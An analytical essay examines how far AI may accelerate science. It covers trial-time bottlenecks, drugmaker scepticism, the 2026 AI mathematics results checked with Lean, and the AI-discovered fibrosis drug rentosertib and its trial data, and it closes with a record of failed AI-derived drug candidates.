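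| Programmes that succeed | With 12-year programmes | With 8-year programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 in 3 | 6.7 | 10 |

Better choices are therefore worth much more than faster thinking. In 2016 Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley made a similar argument about drug research, calculating that a modest improvement in how well laboratory models predict the effects of drugs in people can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of compounds tested. This is the best argument for expecting a lot from better reasoning, but it holds only if an AI can tell in advance which programmes will fail. Reasoning won't reveal this when the failure depends on some fact about the body that nobody has measured.

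Running many programmes at once would also produce more successes a year, but none would arrive sooner. This limits progress when discoveries build on one another. A century has room for about eight 12-year programmes in a row. If faster thinking could shorten each programme to no less than 8 years, eight in a row would still take 64 years.

Amodei's answer is to shorten the trials themselves to about a year per drug, from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The arithmetic supports him, since a trial needs, as a rule of thumb, about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's average benefit in standard deviations. Testing a weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 therefore takes 400 patients in each group, compared with 25 for a strong one with a *d* of 0.8.

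But a strong effect doesn't always make a trial shorter. To find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait until some of the untreated people develop it, which takes years. They could measure a marker in the blood instead, but markers can mislead. Pfizer's torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol, yet more of them died than in the comparison group.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that drugs typically spend 7 to 8 years in the regulatory process, and that AI will overload this system unless governments change it. By his own account, then, the forecast depends partly on governments. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer predictions in place of some tests. For example, a model might predict whether a drug is poisonous, or records of earlier patients might replace part of a control group.

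### How much faster, according to people who make drugs

Vas Narasimhan runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. According to ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, he told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that AI already takes up to two years off the early search for a drug, which lasts four years on average. He expects the whole process to shrink from 12 years to 8 within a decade. He also hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

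Each of these would be a 1.5-fold improvement, so together they would give the same teams about 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5) as many new drugs a year. At that rate, a century of progress would take about 44 years. This is one executive's judgement and isn't based on a published model, but Narasimhan helps to oversee Anthropic, so he has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do. He thinks that biologists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, and that models learn to write code more easily because people understand code much better.

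Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of the American company Vertex, was blunter. He called a claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years "complete BS", according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. Xataka reports that Vertex had about 50 AI companies analyse its data on some 10,000 compounds, and none found a viable drug. It is hard to know how much this result shows, because the report omits the dates and what the companies had to work with, and most collections of 10,000 compounds contain few future drugs, if any. Amodei's argument also concerns a system that plans new experiments, whereas these companies analysed existing data. Rawat, in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, cites a McKinsey consultant's estimate that about a quarter of failures in mid- to late-stage trials come from unintended effects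 elsewhere in the body, which current models predict poorly.

The most optimistic published estimate is that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, as the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They calculate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. They assume this growth will continue until AI matches human researchers, after which total research effort would grow enormously. More thinkers would not mean more laboratories, though, so the estimate depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

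Direct measurements are scarce, and some have been unreliable. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. Economists quoted the figure widely until May 2025, when MIT said it had no confidence in the data. Scientists' impressions may not be reliable either. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the study shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

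### More papers, and ideas that are harder to find

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think it can learn many things only from real use.

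Amodei has a partial answer for medicine. He notes that doctors generally use drugs that work, whereas society has resisted some other technologies. This doesn't address the slow stages before approval, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much the same as the bottleneck argument.

In a later essay, *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they ask whether AI might hold back progress. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by many measures progress has not sped up. If writing papers is not what limits science, AI that helps people write more of them is like adding lanes to a motorway when the queue is at the toll booth. They also worry that predictions without understanding can keep a wrong theory in use. Astronomers who believed the planets went round the Earth kept their predictions fairly accurate by adding more circles to their model,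 and a neural network could do the same for a mistaken theory today.

Some evidence supports this worry. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan listed 294 papers in 17 fields in which information about the test cases had leaked into a model's training and made its predictions look better than they were. In 2026 Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues reported in *Nature* on about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5%. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI, which could explain part of the difference in output. The narrowing makes sense, because AI works best where there is already plenty of data.

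These studies are about people using AI tools, most of them specialised systems, so they provide less evidence about an AI that chooses its own questions. The "alien" hypotheses of Sourati and Evans show that a program can be designed to search where scientists don't. But a system that learned what is interesting from published papers could easily learn to favour the topics fashionable among scientists too.

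Another difficulty is that each new advance seems to take more work than the last. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. The paper also found that progress per researcher across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

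This makes a century of progress a much larger target than it sounds. If productivity keeps halving every 13 years, steady progress would need about 200 times as many researchers at the end of the century as at the start (2 to the power of 100/13). The century's progress would take about 3,900 years at today's level of effort, so achieving it in ten years would need nearly 400 times that effort. But if the number of human researchers stayed the same, they would achieve much less in a century, and AI would need to supply only ten times today's effort to match them in a decade. Amodei compares AI with what human biologists would have achieved unaided but doesn't say how many biologists he assumes.

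Three million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people. If two million people now work in medical research, a round figure chosen for illustration, that is 15 to 150 times today's effort. That would be enough to reach the smaller target but not the larger one.

Whether the decline would affect a machine depends on what causes it. If the cause is Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, a system that has already read everything would largely escape it. But if ideas are getting harder to find because people have already made the easy discoveries, a machine would face the same hard ones. The figures of Bloom and colleagues fit both explanations.

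### What should be visible by now

Amodei doesn't claim that powerful AI has arrived, so the lack of cures in 2026 doesn't refute his forecast. Rawat reports that American regulators have not approved any drug designed by AI, but this doesn't refute it either, because if a drug spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory process, one that entered in 2020 would come out in 2027 or 2028.

But today's systems are already strong enough that some effects should have appeared. The bottleneck formula suggests that these should come first in fields where thinking takes up nearly all the time, and last in fields where people have to wait for patients or build large machines.

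| Field | What faster thinking can't replace | What the forecast implies for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost nothing, since a proof needs no experiment | Important new results, at a clearly faster pace |
| Medicine | Trials in people | Drug candidates found in less time, and more of them surviving the first trials |
| Materials | Making a material and testing it | Predicted materials that laboratories can make and that are better than existing ones |
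| Energy | Building and running large machines | Better designs and better control, but hardly any new power stations |

Amodei's argument also implies that new tools on the scale of CRISPR should soon appear much more often than once a year. ART is not yet such a tool, since nobody knows what it does. Spectacular results in mathematics alone would show that machines can reason very well, but would be little evidence about his medical forecast, which depends on whether better reasoning also leads to fewer failed experiments.

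## Mathematics: discovery where no experiment is needed

The bottleneck formula implies that better reasoning should speed up mathematics before any other field, and important results did start to arrive much faster in the second half of 2026. Mathematics also suits machines because mathematicians publish what they know, the statement of a problem specifies exactly what has to be shown, and anyone with the right training can check a finished proof line by line.

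On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts at once, and on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all. Mathematicians disagree about what these results are worth, partly because hardly anyone understands the proofs yet.

### What a computer can check

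Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, a proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number can start from the fact that an even number is some whole number added to itself. The two numbers are then *x* + *x* and *y* + *y*. Their sum is *x* + *x* + *y* + *y*, which is the same as (*x* + *y*) + (*x* + *y*), again a whole number added to itself. "Which is the same as" is enough on paper, but in Lean the author has to justify each rearrangement with a rule, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

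Formal proofs are much longer than human ones. The ratio of their lengths is called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in 18 pages. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. At 40 lines a page, that is a de Bruijn factor of about 1,700.

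Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "some" instead of "every", Lean would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the Italian software company noze, points out that a file can also add its own axioms, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Epoch's checker accepts a proof only if its statement exactly matches a trusted one and it uses only permitted axioms. A check also can't show that a result matters or that anyone understands it.

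### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Viscosity, the resistance that makes honey flow slowly, tends to smooth out a flow, but for about 90 years nobody could show whether it always does so fast enough to stop a smooth flow from developing a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for six other "Millennium" problems.

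OpenAI says a singularity can form. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it. Clay poses the problem in four versions, and the two that would count as a disproof allow such a force. So OpenAI claims an answer to Clay's question, but its proof doesn't show what happens without the force.

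On 1 September, OpenAI had set its unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Up to 10,000 copies worked for about 88 hours, which is at most 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. They exchanged 2.7 million messages. Writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

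The Lean proof gives mathematicians good reason to believe the result. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

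There is also a dispute about where the idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the Riemann proof, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with an OpenAI tool. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof follows a similar method to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. As with Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's enzyme system, this makes it hard to say how much of the idea was the machine's.

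On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a singularity with no outside force. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) appeared a few days later, nobody outside the team had reported checking it, and the pair had not yet released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

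The 722 manuscripts of October form 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%. A full Lean proof accompanies 42% of the groups, so readers have to judge the other 216 or so for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot.

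A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

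Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. Others couldn't follow what they read. A senior mathematician tried reading the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). But some of the results are clearly important. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than today's methods do. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The proof has a Lean version, but almost nobody understood it when it came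 out.

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so 372 successes would be a rate of about 9%. The true rate could be higher, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of problem are still too hard for it.

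It isn't clear who chose the questions either. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model poses its own problems. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked, and it has published the prompts for only ten of the results. If the mathematicians are right, some of the problems may have been open only because nobody had posed them, which would make solving them less impressive. But finding good questions would also be an achievement, close to what Hassabis thinks AI still lacks.

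Later in October the company announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and disclosed even less. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. There is little reason to count it as a result until other experts can read it.

### Sixteen years to read one proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a known formula for their average spacing. Alpöge chose the approach to the proof, and Claude supplied steps that Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

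Someone who spent ten seconds on each line of the code, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it. People may still be able to understand the idea, since Alpöge himself says the code is full of "garbage" and expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary. But nobody yet has the explanation mathematicians wanted. Almost all of them already believed the hypothesis, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford said they wanted to know why it was true.

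People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with colleagues a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Epoch's test addresses some of the complaints about OpenAI's release. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists all the problems Erdős is known to have posed, 652 of them unsolved in August 2026. He picked 68 he thought especially interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean.

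GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
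| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that this is false.

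Astra failed to solve the other 63 problems in 172 attempts. Writing everything in Lean is a lot of extra work, so the model might have found some proofs that it couldn't formalise within the budget. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts those took.

### Wide reading or hard thinking?

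A machine that has read all of mathematics could succeed by connecting results that no one person knew, much as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to open problems, then had to admit that it had found them in existing papers through a literature search, which was still useful.

The Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 is a better test. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, it has 12, because five steps along, or three along and four across, both cover one unit (3² + 4² = 5²). Finer grids can do better still, but the number of neighbours grows extremely slowly, and Erdős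 conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

The model found arrangements that do by replacing the whole numbers behind the grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that seems to have little to do with points on a surface. The key theorem about those systems was already known, so the proof connected distant fields without inventing a new one.

Wide reading wasn't enough by itself, though. Jacob Tsimerman, a leading number theorist, had once tried and failed to disprove the same conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. He knew the number theory, but the disproof also required seeing how to use it and carrying the argument through. Epoch's test also suggests that access to the literature isn't enough, since all five models could search the same 476,000 mathematics papers and only Astra solved anything.

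Other successes relied more on recent work. In August OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American found that experts disagreed. One proof, about whether finite rearrangements can approximate infinite groups, combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers without citing them properly. None of this shows a machine using a kind of mathematics that people can't follow. The Riemann proof might, but it is still too long and untidy for anyone to tell.

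### What other sciences lack

Some of these results could help other fields directly. In October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-held assumption that no algorithm can solve certain problems much faster than exhaustive search. If the disproof holds up, it could matter for computational biology, although a method that is faster in theory can still be useless in practice.

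Mistakes are also unusually easy to recover from in mathematics. An AI system can try thousands of bad arguments, because Lean rejects them with almost no time or computation. If Astra's 172 failed attempts had been month-long laboratory experiments, running them one after another would have taken more than 14 years. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, and AI has made no comparable progress on the best-known open problems about materials.

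We can learn little about real fluids even from the Navier–Stokes result. Water is made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before a singularity forms. Someone would have to measure the water to find out what it does at that point.

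## Rentosertib: machine reasoning in drug discovery

Medicine has nothing like the proof checker Lean, so doctors can find out whether a drug works only by giving it to patients and waiting, often for years. Rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease, is a good case for studying what AI can add under these conditions, because software both picked the protein to target and proposed molecules to block it. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, gave it to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, in September 2026.

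Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars and stiffens the lungs until the patient can't get enough oxygen. "Idiopathic" means that doctors don't know the cause. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years. The two main drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the scarring but don't stop it.

### How software picked the target

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on in the body, usually a protein. Insilico's program PandaOmics looks for targets by ranking genes, which carry the instructions for making proteins. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used it. The company gave the program measurements from patients' lung tissue, including gene activity. Some of its methods looked for genes that behave differently in diseased tissue, others looked for proteins that interact with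 those already linked to the disease, and others searched articles, clinical trials and grant applications. The program then combined the methods' rankings into one list.

People limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. They asked only for kinases that a small molecule could block and that few people had studied in this disease. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

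Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, said in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had ever linked TNIK to fibrosis, but this is true only of a direct link. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK with several signalling systems that drive scarring, and cancer researchers had already made molecules that block TNIK. The link between TNIK and fibrosis has the same form as Swanson's idea about fish oil, since some articles connected TNIK with these signalling systems and others connected the systems with scarring.

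Insilico tested PandaOmics much as Tshitoyan's team tested its program for materials, by training it on older data and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. The test has the same weakness, because it rewards predicting which targets will become popular.

### From the target to a pill

Other researchers had already used X-ray crystallography to work out the three-dimensional shape of TNIK. Kinases such as TNIK take a phosphate group from ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells, so a drug that fills the pocket where ATP sits will stop the enzyme. Insilico's scientists took the usual approach of targeting this pocket. They then used another program, Chemistry42, to generate molecules that would attach to a particular point in the pocket and reach into a cavity behind it. Such cavities differ more between kinases than the ATP pocket does, so a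 molecule that uses one is less likely to block the wrong enzymes.

Chemists made and tested the most promising molecules. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK but would have made poor drugs, because they hardly dissolved, liver enzymes broke them down quickly, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs from the body. Further rounds of changes and tests produced rentosertib.

Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase in Insilico's tests. At higher concentrations it also blocks several other kinases known to promote scarring, so the pill could work partly by blocking those. But when the team reduced the activity of the TNIK gene in lung cells, the effects were similar to the drug's.

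| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing to work on fibrosis | Insilico's scientists |
| Ranking possible targets | PandaOmics |
| Limiting the list to little-studied kinases | Insilico's scientists |
| Working out the shape of TNIK | Other researchers, earlier |
| Choosing which pocket to block | Insilico's scientists |
| Proposing molecules | Chemistry42 |
| Making, testing and improving them | Chemists and biologists, with help from software |
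| Testing the pill in people | Doctors, volunteers and patients |

PandaOmics and Chemistry42 are specialised systems. PandaOmics uses language models, but only as one of several ways to score genes. People handled the steps that needed broader judgement, such as choosing the pocket or deciding which faults to fix first. Newer systems such as Robin and Google's AI co-scientist are meant to automate some of these steps.

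TNIK was also a convenient target. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that this method suits proteins that mostly keep one shape, and that researchers already knew TNIK's structure well.

### Seventy-one patients

New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. The shares in the table are rough American figures from the regulator's description of the phases, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

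| Phase | Main question | People | Share that move on | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | About 70% | Several trials, one with 78 healthy volunteers |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | About 33% | 71 patients, 12 weeks |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in large numbers? | 300 to 3,000 | 25 to 30% | 320 patients, 52 weeks |

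After phase 1 trials in healthy people, Insilico tested rentosertib in patients in a phase 2a trial, a small, early version of phase 2. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three doses, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

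*AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial, reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. Two other groups of 18 took 30 mg, one group once a day and the other twice. The company describes a trend towards better results at higher doses.

These averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true average, runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. The gap between the groups is about 119 ml. Combining the two intervals in the standard way gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 ml for the gap, which includes zero, or no benefit. The intervals also imply a standard deviation of about 180 ml within each group, so the gap is about 0.65 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for trial sizes, reliably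 detecting a gap this large takes 16/0.65², or about 38 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had.

One patient made a large difference to the placebo result. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, Insilico reported a fall of 62.3 ml on placebo in November 2024, three times the 20.3 ml it later published. Kasianov (2025), in *AI-Designed Drug Reaches Clinical Validation*, mentions an extra analysis that leaves out two patients, one of them on placebo, whose readings differed by more than 600 ml between two visits before treatment began. If the earlier figure also left out the placebo patient, that person's lung capacity must have risen by about 650 ml during the trial (17 × −20.3 minus 16 × −62.3). This is implausible for someone with this disease, so the starting measurement was probably wrong. Leaving the patient out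 makes rentosertib look better, but also shows how much one bad reading can matter in a group of 17.

The placebo group did unusually well even by the published figure. In two much larger trials of nintedanib, patients on placebo lost 78.8 ml in 12 weeks and those on the drug lost 25.4 ml, according to *Efficacy and safety of nintedanib in patients with advanced idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. About half the patients in the rentosertib trial were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, which may explain some of the difference.

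AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious health problems, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports the researchers' warning that the groups were small, the trial was short and all the patients lived in China.

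Other drugs for this disease have looked good at this stage and then failed. In a phase 2a trial with 23 patients, those who took ziritaxestat gained 8 ml of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 87 ml. Two phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients then found no benefit, and more patients died on the drug than on placebo. AJMC (2024) describes the same pattern with zinpentraxin alfa and pamrevlumab. But nerandomilast, which also began with a 12-week trial, slowed the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks in phase 3, and American regulators approved it in October 2025.

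Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will compare one dose a day with placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Its main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over a year. It should run until the end of 2029, and Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the trial's start if all goes well.

Insilico took about 18 months to find the target and settle on a molecule, finishing in February 2021. The company says this stage takes two and a half to four years on average in the industry, so it would have saved between one and two and a half years. Such figures need some caution. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that critics of a well-known earlier case of AI drug design complained that its timeline left out the work of building the model. The gap between the last patient finishing phase 2a in August 2024 and the first beginning phase 3 was more than two years, longer than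 the whole search for the molecule. If regulators approve rentosertib in 2030, the whole process will have taken more than ten years.

### What AlphaFold predicts

Chemistry42 needed the shape of TNIK, but nobody had worked out the shapes of most proteins. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that Goldfeder and colleagues use as their main example of a specialist, largely solved this problem by predicting a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and it folds into a shape that determines what it can do.

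AlphaFold uses evidence from evolution. If two positions far apart in a protein's chain tend to change together across related proteins in many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had already determined. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error for the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

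In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experiments had covered. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Insilico has used AlphaFold, though not for rentosertib. In 2023 it reported that it had used AlphaFold's prediction for CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, to find a molecule that bound to the protein. It found the molecule within 30 days, after making only seven. But the molecule bound to CDK20 about 2,000 times more weakly than rentosertib binds to TNIK, so it was only a starting point.

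AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for a protein, but many proteins move between several shapes, and a drug may fit only some of them. The newer AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Neither version shows whether blocking a protein would help a patient.

Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, stresses that a molecule that binds to a target is still far from being a drug. It also has to reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough, avoid harming the patient and treat the disease. Databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but only thousands of drugs are on sale.

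He also explains why AlphaFold did so well. AI works best with many relevant examples, a clear goal and quick, cheap feedback. AlphaFold could learn from decades of known protein shapes, and evolution has kept folding so similar across species that data from bacteria help with human proteins. Findings about diseases such as Alzheimer's transfer between species much less well. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will predict whether a drug will work in people.

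### How AI-derived drugs have done so far

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues searched the records of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their widely quoted percentages. In phase 1, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded, which is the source of the 80 to 90% figure. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. The label "AI-discovered" also included old drugs for which software had suggested a new use.

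The usual success rate in phase 1 is between 40 and 65%, so 21 out of 24 is impressive. But phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes use familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The advantage disappears in phase 2, the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

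Four out of ten matches the historical average for phase 2, which that review puts at about 40%. A newer count from the news site PYMNTS gives 29% for the industry and 45% for AI companies. The newer figures look encouraging, but they too come from limited data. Ten drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, concedes that AI-derived drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, because too few have finished the late stages, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

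Several well-known candidates have failed. The table draws on *AI in Drug Discovery*, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, and Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

| Drug and company | Disease | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after phase 1, though it seemed safe |
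| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | Cancer | Stopped after a competitor's data suggested that this approach had little effect |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | No better than placebo |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Little effect |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed to get past an early trial |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Leukaemia | Stopped in August 2025 after two deaths related to treatment |

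Only the last of these clearly failed on safety. Most of the others failed, or seemed likely to fail, because they didn't help patients enough.

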